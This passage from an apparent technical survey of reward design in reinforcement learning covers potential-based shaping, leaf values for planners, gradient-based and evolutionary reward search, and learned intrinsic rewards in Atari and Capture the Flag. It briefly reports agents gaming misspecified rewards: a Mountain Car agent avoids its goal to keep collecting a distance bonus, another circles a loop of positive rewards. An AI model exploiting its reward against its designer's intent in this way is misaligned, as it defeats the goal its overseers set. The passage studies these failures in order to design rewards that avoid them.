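If the doorway has only learned value, that value fades and the robot stops going there. With shaping, the robot still receives 0.25 on arriving at the doorway, but returning to the corridor gives it 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.32. After discounting, the round trip comes to 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.32 = −0.038, the same as waiting two steps in the corridor. Once the robot's estimates reflect this, it has no reason to make the trip. A primary reward of 0.5 for being at the doorway does not fade or cancel out, so the robot will stay there for the rest of its lifetime.

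That persistence is useful only if the mail room reopens. In the step condition of Boxes, the boxes stay empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues expect only a primary reward to keep the agent opening them, because learned value has no food to predict and shaping's effect would have to last through thousands of steps of learning.

Their more basic objection to shaping is that it preserves the optimal policy, which is of limited use to an agent that can't reach it. The forager that could not see its worm was already following the best policy for its mistaken model. Adding a potential to each state would not change that policy, whereas inverse recency made a different policy best.

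The argument is weaker where the agent's only problem is a short life. A potential that is higher when the agent isn't thirsty could give it an early signal, before it has learned the value of water. The agent would gain reward with each drink and lose a matching amount when thirst returned. The Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes searches didn't include such rewards, because their candidates depended only on the current state, not on the change between states. So those searches show that the winning rewards beat the objective reward, but not whether they would have beaten good shaping.

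### Values at the end of a plan

Chess programs can rarely search to the end of a game. Since Claude Shannon's work in 1950, programmers have had them look some moves ahead and add a score for the position reached. Researchers call this score a *leaf-evaluation heuristic* because it applies at the leaves of the planner's tree of possible futures.

Sorg proved that leaf values and potential-based shaping amount to the same thing. Suppose a planner looks H steps ahead and adds L(s_H) for the state where the plan ends. The plan is then worth its objective reward plus γ^H L(s_H). If the designer instead uses L as a potential, the telescoping sum gives

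objective reward + γ^H L(s_H) − L(s₀).

The two totals differ only by L(s₀), which is the same for every plan.

General rewards include both methods as special cases and can do more, because they can depend on the path. Suppose two routes of equal length lead from the same start to the same exit, and neither brings any objective reward. A leaf value must give them the same score because they end in the same place, but a reward function can penalise one for passing through a dark room.

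The seven-square corridor, with its doorway halfway to the goal, shows the difference in numbers.

| Addition to the goal reward | Steps to goal, looking 3 ahead | Steps to goal, looking 6 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 6 |
| Potential of 0.1 at the doorway only | 11 | 6 |
| Reward of 0.1 for each step at the doorway | 6 | Never arrives |
| Potential equal to the true value of every square | 6 | 6 |

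With a potential only at the doorway, the short-sighted agent favors three-step plans that end there, regardless of when they reach it. From one square away, moving there now, waiting first, and stepping back first all score the same. The doorway reward accumulates from the moment of arrival, so the agent goes there as soon as it can. This reward also traps the agent that looks six steps ahead, which the potential cannot do.

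If a planner's only limitation is that it stops too early, accurate leaf values are enough to correct it, so Sorg studied planners that also make errors before they reach the leaves. One method, Sparse Sampling, saves time by sampling a few possible outcomes of each action instead of considering them all. This makes its estimates noisy, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and the planner independently estimates each at +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher estimate will average 0.5.

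Another method, UCT, tries many sequences of moves and rates each first move by the average result of the sequences that began with it. In the early sequences, many of the moves after the first are poor. Suppose a narrow path always leads to the goal if the agent makes no mistakes, but 60 of the planner's first 100 attempts fall into a pit along the way. The path then scores 0.4 when it should score 1. Deeper planning leaves more room for such errors, and a number added at the end of each sequence is poorly suited to correcting them.

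### Marble Maze and Othello

To test this, Sorg used Marble Maze, a 5 × 5 grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal scores 1, and both the goal and the pits send the agent back to the start. Each trial used a new maze, and the agent learned a model of how moves turn out in it. Sorg's gradient method, PGRD, adjusted either a general reward or a set of leaf values while the agent acted.

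In the tests with the Sparse Sampling planner, moves went sideways 20% of the time and the planner sampled only two outcomes per action. Over 120,000 steps, averaged across 100 trials, the general rewards did better than learned leaf values at each planning depth tested, from one step to four. They brought the agent close to optimal behaviour. Sampling errors caused problems even with exact leaf values, and an agent using those values did better looking one step ahead than three.

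UCT showed the same pattern in a version where moves never failed. The planner tried 100 sequences per decision, and Sorg averaged the results of 50 trials. Looking 15 steps ahead instead of 5 helped agents that used only the objective reward but hurt agents that used leaf values. General rewards led to near-optimal behaviour at every depth. At depth 5, the leaf values that PGRD had tuned for this planner also beat the exact ones, so the true value of a position isn't always the most useful one for a planner that makes mistakes.

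In the maze, the general reward had a separate number for every combination of square, action and next square, while the leaf values had one number per square. A reward table that large can encode the right move in every square. The general reward's advantage may therefore have come from having more numbers to adjust, as well as from depending on the path.

Sorg removed this difference in Othello. Both kinds of agent had 64 adjustable numbers, one for each square. They added the numbers for squares held by their own pieces and subtracted those for squares held by the opponent's. Agents with leaf values counted only the position at the end of a planned sequence, while agents with the general reward counted every position along the way, so a square captured early and held brought reward repeatedly. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The agents learned over 50,000 games against a fixed UCT opponent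 that used the objective reward and looked equally far ahead.

| Moves each player looks ahead | Result after learning |
|---|---|
| 2 | General rewards did no better than leaf values |
| 16 | General rewards beat all the leaf values tested |
| 32 | No significant difference between the best general reward and the best leaf values |

Sorg expected the result at 2 moves, where short sequences leave little room for error. At 32 moves, 100 sequences were probably too few for any reward to make up for the planner's mistakes. The 16-move agent with the general reward also played against the 2-move opponent and averaged about 0.94 per game, compared with 0.88 for a 2-move agent whose leaf values came from a million games of self-play. The agents differ in both depth and reward, so the scores don't isolate the effect of either. When rewards had the same number of adjustable parameters, making the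 reward depend on the path helped in one of the three settings.

### Shaping what the agent knows

Exploration bonuses usually depend on what an agent has already seen, so a potential that depends only on its present state cannot express them. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, let the potential depend on the agent's whole history. In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed that provides reliable food. One time in ten, a nearby bush has better food, but the trip uses energy. A caterpillar that has checked the bush and come back is on the same weed as before, but is better off because it now knows where to eat. Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of its situation into the *value of opportunity*, which is what its location is worth given its initial beliefs, and the *value of information*, which is what its observations have added.

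If φ(h) is the potential of a history h, the bonus at step t is

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1)),

and it telescopes just as before, this time over the agent's whole course of learning. The best way to learn with the bonus is therefore also the best way to learn without it. No other form of bonus guarantees this for every problem.

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem by training agents to learn. Each agent had ten pulls on two levers to find the better one. One lever paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. Untrained agents switched levers too much. The experimenters counted how many times an agent pulled whichever lever had paid out first, and used that count in two ways. As a potential, it taught agents to settle on a lever sooner, and they still reached the best strategy. When the count was used as a plain reward, agents stuck with the first lever to pay out, even if it was the bad one.

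Most designers care more about the policy an agent ends up with than about whether it learned in the best way. To protect that final policy, Lidayan and colleagues require the potential to be bounded and never to fall. This limits how much bonus the agent can still gain, and eventually the remaining amount is too small to outweigh any real difference in reward. In their example, an agent chooses among 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. A potential equal to the number of different levers tried can't rise after the hundredth, and agents that used it explored more and then settled on the right lever. Other agents got a bonus of ten times the entropy, or variety, of their last ten pulls. With natural logarithms, ten different pulls earn a bonus of about 23, which is more than the reward from the best lever, and these agents kept switching away from it.

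On this account, a designer can safely reward the total an agent has seen or learned so far, such as the number of different states visited or the certainty gained about how the world works, by turning the bonus into a potential. Bonuses for the latest behaviour, such as entropy or the error in the agent's last prediction, can go up and down forever. An agent with a prediction-error bonus may end up watching a television that changes channels at random, because it never learns to predict the next picture. To make this bonus safe, Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting it into an ordinary potential for states that a fixed model predicts badly and a potential for the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached so far.

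In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode ends at the goal or after 200 steps. Adding a direct reward for distance from the bottom got the car further up early in training, but the agent then learned to avoid the goal to keep collecting that reward. Using distance as an ordinary potential avoided this problem but didn't help. Agents learned fastest, and still reached the goal, with a potential based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far.

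Inverse recency, the reward that worked best for the forager, does not meet these conditions. It rises and falls with every move, as it must to keep the forager searching. A count of different squares visited would be safe, but it would stop rising after nine squares, leaving the agent no further reason to search.

### Keeping or changing the best policy

With a policy-preserving reward, a badly chosen potential may slow the agent's learning, but it gives the agent no lasting incentive to do the wrong thing, even if its planner improves or it lives longer. Such rewards may also need less tuning. Jeon, Heim and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that potentials barely sped up learning in a walking robot, but made the results depend much less on the size of each reward.

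Policy-preserving methods have done less well on hard exploration problems. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues proposed one that lets an agent collect exploration bonuses throughout an episode and takes them all back at the last step. It worked in small grid worlds. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, then tried it on Montezuma's Revenge, a long video game in which points are rare, and the agent never scored. Because later rewards are discounted, the penalty at the last step has to be much larger than the early bonuses it cancels. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 at the start requires a penalty of about 23,000 at the end.

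Another method faded the bonus to zero by the middle of training. As the bonus ran out, the agent's score dropped and did not recover. A plain novelty bonus, which can change the best policy, did better than both methods.

This doesn't show that the agent needed a different goal, because Forbes and colleagues also found a policy-preserving method that worked. It uses the agent's estimates of future points to check each action, and adjusts the bonus only where the bonus would make a worse action look better or a better one look worse. In 20 runs, a version that phased in these adjustments during training scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038). The method relies on information about the particular game, so it does not have to take the form of a potential, and its guarantee depends on how accurate the agent's estimates become.

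All of these guarantees concern an agent that ends up close to the best policy for its reward. For such an agent, changing which policy is best brings a risk and no lasting benefit. A designer has the strongest reason to change it when the agent has a fault that experience won't correct, like the forager's missing memory, and the designer expects the fault to remain. If a later version of the forager could remember where it had searched, it would still get most of its reward for visiting places it had not been recently.

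## How can a good reward be found?

Simulating whole lifetimes for every candidate reward soon takes too much computation. In Hungry-Thirsty, one lifetime for each of the 3,240 candidates takes 243 million steps, and a reliable average needs many lifetimes per candidate. The number of candidates also grows exponentially with the number of features. A fourth outcome in Fish-or-Bait would have raised it from 59,319 to 2.3 million. Sorg later worked with a reward that had 324 adjustable numbers, which would give about 10⁹⁷ candidates even if each number could take only two values.

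Researchers therefore need ways to avoid testing most candidates. One is to create new reward functions by altering or combining those that scored well. Another is to calculate, from how the agent works, which small change to its reward would raise the designer's score.

### Breeding reward functions

Genetic programming treats each reward function as a small program. The search starts with random programs, simulates agents that use them and keeps the programs whose agents score best. It then makes new programs by altering the survivors or swapping parts between them, and repeats this for many generations. For example, one survivor might give a reward of 0.5 when the agent is not hungry and −0.01 otherwise, while another gives −0.04 when the agent is thirsty and 0 otherwise. Replacing the first program's −0.01 with the second program produces a reward for eating with a thirst penalty of 0.04,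 the penalty that did best in the exhaustive search.

Niekum evolved rewards for Hungry-Thirsty in this way. When the programs could use the agent's coordinates, the search had more programs to cover, and it lagged behind until about the tenth generation. In other runs, Niekum added two or four random integers as inputs. Progress slowed very little, which suggests that the search soon favoured programs that ignored these inputs.

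In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) write that searching for a reward may be especially useful when the agent may face any of several environments, when its environment changes, or when its life is short. In their version of Hungry-Thirsty, the agent received the evolved reward in addition to its ordinary one. This produced a statistically significant but slight gain when the environment stayed the same, and a larger gain when the environment changed or the agent's life was short.

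A more sophisticated search does not always find a better reward. Metoyer's evolutionary search only matched random search on the two tasks in its own study. It used CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards those that score well.

Genetic programming makes its changes blindly. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), this flexibility required many evaluations, and researchers now use code-writing language models to propose better-informed changes. The models can take as input a description of the task, the environment's code and comments on earlier attempts. In *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025), the program that proposes rewards is itself trained on how well agents perform with them. Its rewards beat those from random search, and on household tasks and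 mathematics problems they improved as it trained.

Testing a proposed reward still requires training an agent with it. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) gives a coding agent a fixed number of samples, and each reward it submits uses one sample for a full training run. The coding agent can submit several rewards at once and study the results before its next attempt.

### Policy gradient for reward design

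Evolution tests each candidate reward in separate lifetimes, without using what the designer knows about how the agent turns reward into behaviour. Sorg, Singh and Lewis use that knowledge in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* to improve an agent's reward during a single lifetime. Their method, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), applies to agents that plan with a model T(s′|s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

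The reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁x₁(s, a) + … + wₙxₙ(s, a)

One feature might be 1 when the agent eats and 0 otherwise, and another might measure how long ago the agent last visited a square. PGRD adjusts only the weights w.

The planner turns this reward into a score for each action. If it looks one step ahead, the score Q₁(s, a) is just R(s, a). If it looks H steps ahead, the score is

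Q_H(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) max_b Q_(H−1)(s′, b).

The agent then chooses action a with probability

μ(a) = e^(τQ(a)) / Σ_b e^(τQ(b)).

This formula, called a *softmax*, makes actions with higher scores more likely. A larger τ makes the agent pick the highest-scoring action more often. Some randomness is necessary because if the agent always picked that action, a tiny change in a weight would usually leave its behaviour the same, and the method would have no direction in which to adjust the weight.

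Next, PGRD calculates how each weight affects each score. Raising w_k by a small amount raises R(s, a) by that amount times x_k(s, a), so

∂Q_H(s, a)/∂w_k = x_k(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) ∂Q_(H−1)(s′, b*)/∂w_k,

where b* is the action with the highest score in s′. This has the same form as the planning formula, so the agent can calculate both together. Call the result G_k(a). It is the discounted amount of feature k that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its plan. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of weights, whereas enumeration takes time exponential in it.

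The last part connects the agent's choices to the designer's objective. For each weight, the agent keeps a running record, or *trace*, of how that weight influenced its recent choices. After taking action a, it updates the trace:

z_k ← ξz_k + τ[G_k(a) − Σ_b μ(b)G_k(b)]

The bracket is positive if the chosen action promises more of feature k than the agent's average choice does. The factor ξ, between 0 and 1, makes older choices fade. When the next objective reward r arrives, the agent changes the weight:

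w_k ← w_k + α(r z_k − λw_k)

Here α is the learning rate, and λ pulls the weights towards zero to stop them growing without limit. The agent chooses its actions using R, but r comes from the designer's objective, so the agent can't raise its weights simply by collecting a lot of its own reward.

A case with a single choice shows why this works. If action a brings objective reward r(a), the average score is Σ_a μ(a)r(a). Its derivative with respect to w_k is

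Σ_a μ(a) r(a) ∂ln μ(a)/∂w_k,

and for a softmax, ∂ln μ(a)/∂w_k is exactly τ times the bracket in the trace formula. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by acting, multiplying each reward by that quantity and averaging. The trace extends the estimate to rewards that arrive several steps after the choice that led to them.

### One update by hand

Suppose the parcel robot starts at the far end of a two-square corridor that leads to the doorway and then the mail room. On each step the robot can go forward or wait. Its reward has a weight of 1 for delivering and 0.1 for stepping into the doorway. The designer's objective counts only deliveries. The robot looks two steps ahead, with γ = 0.9, τ = 10, ξ = 0.9, α = 0.01 and λ = 0.

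From the far end, the robot can plan as far as the doorway but not the mail room. In this plan, going forward yields 0.9 of the doorway feature, for a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and waiting yields 0. The softmax gives going forward a probability of e^0.9/(e^0.9 + 1), or 71%. If the robot goes forward, the doorway trace becomes 10 × (0.9 − 0.71 × 0.9), or about 2.60. The table shows the robot's progress up to its delivery.

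| Robot goes forward from | Score for forward | Score for waiting | Probability of forward | Doorway trace afterwards | Objective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far end of corridor | 0.09 | 0 | 71% | 2.60 | 0 |
| Near end of corridor | 1.00 | 0.09 | 99.99% | 2.34 | 0 |
| Doorway | 1.00 | 0.90 | 73% | 2.11 | 1 |

The second and third choices add almost nothing to the doorway trace, so it shrinks by a tenth each time. When the delivery brings an objective reward of 1, the doorway weight rises to 0.1 + 0.01 × 2.11 = 0.121. The next time the robot is at the far end, it will go forward with 75% probability.

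If the robot had waited first, the trace would have been −6.40 instead of 2.60. The robot waits with probability 29% and goes forward with probability 71%, so the two values average to about zero. Over many trips, the doorway weight rises because the delivery comes sooner after going forward than after waiting, so less of the trace has faded by then.

### PGRD in the foraging world

Sorg tested PGRD in a version of the 3 × 3 foraging world in which moves fail 10% of the time and an agent needs to look seven steps ahead to plan perfectly. The agents looked between one and seven steps ahead and learned an accurate model as they went. They started with the objective reward, and Sorg compared them with agents that kept it.

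In the first test, the reward had 324 weights, one for every combination of observation and action. The agent that looked seven steps ahead gained nothing from changing its reward, since it could already plan all the way to the worm. Agents that looked fewer steps ahead all improved, and within 5,000 steps they came close to the best possible score. Agents that planned further ahead did better for the same amount of experience.

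A second reward had only four features: eating, a constant, the time since the agent last visited a square and the time since it last took a given action there. With this reward, agents that looked four to six steps ahead came close to the best score sooner than they did with the 324-weight reward. Agents that looked fewer than four steps ahead levelled off below that score and needed a more detailed reward.

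Next, Sorg gave agents a model that left out the walls between the corridors and never corrected it. A reward with enough weights can make up for any such error. Suppose the designer wants the planner to give each action the score C(s, a). With unlimited planning depth, the reward

R(s, a) = C(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) max_b C(s′, b)

produces exactly those scores, because planning adds back the term that the reward subtracts. This works however wrong T is, as long as the reward uses the same T as the planner.

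PGRD found good rewards for these agents, but learning took more than ten times as long as with an accurate model. Agents that looked further ahead learned even more slowly, because their plans relied more on the faulty model. The agent that looked only one step ahead learned fastest, because it never used the model. All the agents eventually reached the best possible score. Sorg had to start the agents' weights near zero, because agents that started with the objective reward explored too poorly to learn a better one.

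The third test returned to worms that the agents could see only from the same square, which made their models wrong again. The 324-weight reward did poorly because it couldn't depend on where the agent had already looked. With the four-feature reward, which could, PGRD improved the scores at every planning depth, though only slightly for agents that looked one step ahead. Planning further ahead lowered the scores of agents that kept the objective reward but raised the scores of those that adjusted their reward.

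These agents improved their rewards within one lifetime, but tuning the method took many lifetimes. For each planning depth, Sorg tried a range of values for α and ξ and reported the results for the best pair. A designer who had to choose these settings in advance might see smaller gains.

### Convergence

Sorg and colleagues proved that PGRD's weights settle, with probability 1, at stable points of an approximate gradient. Such a point usually corresponds to a local optimum, where small changes to the weights no longer help but a very different reward might still do better. The gradient is approximate because the trace fades, so the method gives too little credit to choices whose effects appear late. A larger ξ reduces this error.

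The proof requires learning rates that shrink over time, a positive λ, a fixed model and an agent with a finite number of internal states. It also requires the agent's long-run average score not to depend on where it starts, which rules out worlds where one mistake does permanent damage. Sorg's experiments kept α constant and set λ to zero, and most of the foraging agents kept learning their models, so the proof does not strictly cover these experiments. Their results show that the method can work under looser conditions.

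The proof also doesn't limit how long convergence takes. More recent work on *bilevel reinforcement learning*, which also searches for a policy inside a search over rewards, does. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) lists an earlier method whose number of iterations grows as ε^−2.5, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 5.7. But this theory evaluates each reward at its optimal policy, which a bounded agent may never find.

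### Gradients through a lifetime of learning

PGRD differentiates through a plan. When an agent learns by trial and error, a reward also changes its value estimates, which change its choices and therefore what it experiences afterwards. Dabney and Barto handle this by recording a SARSA agent's whole lifetime, then working backwards from the last step, using the chain rule to estimate how each reward affected the final score. They then adjust the reward and simulate another lifetime.

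In Boxes, 30 lifetimes were enough to find a reward that scored 13,833, slightly more than the 13,374 of the reward Singh and colleagues selected for Q-learning. In Hungry-Thirsty, the method needed more than 100 lifetimes and did slightly worse than the best reward from the exhaustive search, but it took minutes, while other searches took hours.

This method can stall at the start because an agent that never eats scores zero, which leaves no gradient to follow. Most random rewards in Hungry-Thirsty produce such agents, so Dabney and Barto made a random change to the reward whenever an agent ate nothing. The calculated gradients also tended to grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and the search could get stuck at a local optimum.

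Dabney and Barto also tried a shortcut that needs no search over rewards. In a three-room world with a fixed goal, they computed the optimal value function and used its values directly as the agent's reward. The agent did worse than one with random negative rewards. It stayed near a square that was not the goal, probably because it had found a loop of positive rewards. When they used the same values as potentials for shaping, the agent did as well as it did with the reward found by gradient ascent.

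### Charging for the search

A better reward may not justify the resources needed to find it. Bratman and colleagues therefore went beyond weak mitigation, which requires only that a better reward exist, and tested for strong mitigation, which also counts the resources used in the search against the agent.

Let c be the time allowed per decision and θ the planner's settings, such as how far it looks ahead. Write J(R_O, θ) for the score of an ordinary planner with the objective reward and J_N(θ) for the score of the same planner when it also searches for its own reward. Strong mitigation holds at c if

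max J_N(θ) > max J(R_O, θ),

where each maximum covers only the settings that fit within c. Searching for a reward takes time, so the planner on the left usually has to look less far ahead than the one on the right. Its score also includes any mistakes it makes while trying out poor rewards.

Bratman and colleagues built agents with two parts. The inner part, the actor, plans and acts using its current reward. The outer part, the critic, uses the objective reward to choose the actor's next reward. The search for a policy has to happen inside the search for a reward, because no policy is better than another for the actor until the actor has a reward to maximise.

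One kind of critic uses PGRD. Another chooses from a fixed list of 125 reward functions, much as a gambler chooses among slot machines. Unlike a slot machine, a reward function can take many steps to evaluate, because the actor may walk a long way before its first meal and starts wherever it was when the previous reward ended. The critic therefore keeps each reward for a while before judging it. If the actor's average score under every reward stabilizes in a finite time, this kind of critic will, with high probability, come close to the score of the best reward on the list.

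The two-part agents did better when time was short:

| World and planner | When searching for a reward paid off |
|---|---|
| Small foraging world, complete search to a fixed depth | Below about 0.22 ms per decision |
| Larger foraging world with pits, correct model | Below about 8 ms |
| Foraging world with dark rooms, incorrect model supplied | Below about 2 ms |
| Taxi, correct model | Below about 4 ms |
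| Larger foraging and dark-room worlds, model learned by the agent | At every time tested |

The times depend on 2012 computers, but most rows show the same pattern as the corridor, where a new reward stopped helping once the agent could plan far enough. In the last row, the new rewards helped partly by making the agents explore, which improved their models. The ordinary planners explored only by acting at random on a tenth of their steps, so a better exploration method might have narrowed the gap.

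In the taxi world, an agent has to collect a passenger at one of four places and deliver them to another. The critic could choose among 36 rewards, most of which rewarded the agent when the taxi or the passenger was at a particular location. A critic that searched for a single fixed reward did badly, because a reward for reaching the passenger is little help once the passenger is on board. A critic that used Q-learning to choose a reward for each situation did much better, in effect giving the taxi a series of subgoals. This critic stopped working well when the taxi also had to learn its model, perhaps because the same reward then produced different behaviour at different times.

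A search that takes too long to be worthwhile for one agent can still be worthwhile if many agents use the result. For example, if the reward from Metoyer's 1,440-run search halved the length of every later run, 2,880 later runs would save as much time as the search took.

### Searching for a policy instead

A reward matters only for the behaviour it produces, so a designer could instead search directly for a better policy and, in principle, do at least as well.

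PGRD includes this alternative as a special case. When an agent looks only one step ahead, each action's score is its reward, so a table of 324 rewards is a table of preferences over actions. Sorg shows that PGRD then becomes OLPOMDP, a method for improving policies that Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter published in 2000. The foraging experiments therefore compare the two approaches. Searching for a reward was better when the planner had an accurate model, but searching for a policy was faster when the model left out the walls. The model was also wrong when the worm was hidden, but searching for a reward still did better.

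A search for a reward can use information the planner already has. Four weights specify very little about which way to go from each square, and the agent that used them as a policy did poorly. A planner with a map could use the same four features to behave nearly optimally.

Learning offers a similar saving when environments vary. In Hungry-Thirsty, the agent has 36 possible positions and four combinations of hunger and thirst, which makes 144 states. With six actions in each state, there are about 10¹¹² fixed policies, and none would take the best route in every arrangement of food and water. The best reward found is defined by four numbers, and the agent learns the route for itself.

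This comparison is with fixed policies, which are easy to beat. A designer could instead search for a policy that remembers where it found water, or for a better learning algorithm. Bratman and colleagues compared their two-part agents only with planners that used the objective reward, and Sorg's comparison used one fairly simple method of policy search. Neither tested a search for rewards against a strong search for policies with memory, with the same computing time for both.

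## Do larger learning systems show the same result?

Hungry-Thirsty has 144 states, and its best reward could be specified with four numbers. Since 2016, researchers have searched for rewards computed by neural networks or written by language models, in worlds with too many states to list. Their results bear on three separate claims: that a different reward helps, that it helps because the agent is bounded, and that it favours means that recur across tasks, as drinking does in Hungry-Thirsty. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. For example, a learned reward could raise an agent's score by rewarding the right move in each situation, without favouring any recurring means.

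### A bonus for an Atari planner

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) combines PGRD with a neural network. The agent plays Atari video games with the UCT planner, using the game's own software as its model. Before each decision, it simulates 100 sequences of moves, each 100 frames long (less than two seconds of play). Its reward is the change in the game score plus a bonus. The network computes the bonus from the last four screens and has a separate output for each action. PGRD trains the network for up to 5,000 games to raise the score, which is the designer's objective.

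The bonus significantly improved the average score on 18 of 25 games and raised it more than tenfold on four of them. The researchers left out games such as Pong, where the planner already got the highest possible score, so these figures overstate how often a bonus would help.

Computing the bonus raised the time per decision from about 200 to 300 milliseconds. For a fair comparison, Guo and colleagues gave two planners that used only the score slightly more than that extra time. One looked 200 frames ahead, and the other tried 200 sequences. The agent with the bonus beat the better of the two on 15 of the 25 games. The table gives average scores for a few of these games.

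| Game | Score only | Score only, looking twice as far | Score only, twice the sequences | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 33,000 | 22,755 | 826,785 |
| Q*Bert | 2,706 | 6,444 | 4,456 | 47,599 |
| Breakout | 48 | 516 | 79 | 746 |
| Asterix | 11,700 | 99,728 | 77,211 | 60,353 |
| UpNDown | 127,515 | 109,083 | 144,410 | 103,351 |

If the bonus makes up for shallow planning, deeper planning should bring similar gains. It did in Breakout, where looking twice as far ahead closed two-thirds of the gap, and in Asterix, where it did better than the bonus. In StarGunner it closed less than 2% of the gap. Either the planner needs to look much further ahead in that game, or the bonus helps in some other way. The experiment didn't give the bonus to deeper planners, so it doesn't show whether the benefit fades with depth, as it did in the foraging world. The comparison also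 leaves out the time spent training the network.

In Ms. Pacman, the network penalises moves that continue towards an enemy. In Q*Bert, it penalises stepping off the edge of a pyramid, many frames before the agent loses a life from the fall. Both penalties are applied before the harm affects the score. But each game had its own network, so the bonus did not have to capture anything that several tasks share. The network also had an output for every action, so the bonus could come close to specifying a policy.

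### Learning the reward and the policy together

Many agents learn without planning. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, found a way to train a reward for agents that adjust their policy directly. Call the policy's parameters θ and the reward's parameters η. The agent's reward is the objective reward plus λ times a learned reward r_η(s, a). After each episode, the agent updates its policy:

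θ′ = θ + α G(s_t, a_t) ∇_θ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Here π_θ(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and G is the discounted total of both rewards from step t onwards. The update makes an action more likely if a high total followed it.

A second update changes the reward. Let J be the expected discounted total of the objective reward alone. The reward's parameters affect J only through the new policy, so by the chain rule

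∇_η J = ∇_θ′ J · ∇_η θ′.

The old policy and the objective reward do not depend on η, which leaves only the learned reward in the last factor:

∇_η θ′ = αλ Σ_(i≥t) γ^(i−t) ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i) ∇_θ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t).

The algorithm then moves η a small step in the direction of ∇_η J. To save experience, it uses the same episode for both updates and corrects for the difference between the old policy and the new one.

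Suppose the parcel robot is at the doorway and goes forward with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). Going forward delivers the parcel and earns a reward of 1, while waiting earns nothing. Let η be a bonus for going forward, and start with θ = 0, η = 0, α = 0.4 and λ = 1. The robot has a 50% chance of going forward, and does so. The derivative of ln π is 0.5, so θ′ = 0.4 × (1 + η) × 0.5 = 0.2, and the chance of going forward rises to about 55%. A small increase in η would have raised θ′ by 0.2 per unit of η. A small increase in θ′ raises the chance of a delivery by 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, per unit of θ′. The product of these two rates is about 0.05, which is positive, so the bonus goes up.

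Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps for each agent. The learned reward improved the score on all 15, and by more than ten percent on nine of them, on a scale based on human scores. It also beat a constant bonus for staying alive on 13 games. However, they tried several settings of the learned reward and reported the best results, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings, so luck may explain some of the gains.

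A test on five simulated robots avoids this problem because Zheng and colleagues used the same settings for every robot. The objective reward arrived only once every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward significantly improved the performance of four robots and worsened that of the fifth, a four-legged "ant". Agents trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as agents trained on both rewards on three of the robots, better on one and worse on another.

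These results support the claim that a different reward helps, but the researchers did not identify which events the learned reward favoured. The reward for an action varied with the situation, so it was more than a fixed preference for certain buttons. The method accounts only for the reward's effect on the next policy update, so it can easily miss the value of an exploratory step that brings benefits many episodes later.

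### Evolved rewards in Capture the Flag

It is easier to see what agents are rewarded for in Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents to send them back to their base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents that see only the screen and play on randomly generated maps.

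The designer wants the agents to win, but agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing, partly because of how they discount reward. An agent acts 15 times a second with γ = 0.99, so a win counts for 0.22 of its full value ten seconds before the end of the game and about 0.0001 a minute before. For most of the game, the result has almost no weight in the agent's estimates. This discounting is a limit of the agent, and more frequent rewards offset it.

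Jaderberg and colleagues gave each of 30 agents its own rewards for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged. The agents played hundreds of thousands of games with and against each other. Occasionally, an agent estimated to have a poor chance of beating another copied the other's network, rewards and learning settings, and sometimes changed a copied number by 20%. The outer search therefore selected rewards based on how often the agents using them won.

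The clearest test of the evolved rewards compares two populations that had the same kind of network and evolved their learning settings. One used Quake's standard points, which include 6 for capturing a flag, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying one and 1 for picking one up. The other also evolved its rewards. In a simpler version of the game without opponents, pairs of agents captured 14 flags per match with standard points and 23 with evolved rewards. Agents with both evolved rewards and a network working at two speeds captured 37. In the full game, teams of two such agents captured on average 16 more flags than teams of two people.

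The evolved rewards are given for intermediate events, and the same 13 values had to work on every map. The best reward changed as the agents improved. Early in training, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for losing a flag doubled.

But people had chosen the events and decided which were good or bad. Changing a number by 20% can never make it zero or reverse its sign, so evolution could not have found that picking up a flag was worthless or harmful. The experiment shows that the sizes of intermediate rewards matter, but it is weaker evidence that a search would select those events to reward.

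### Rewards trained over many lifetimes

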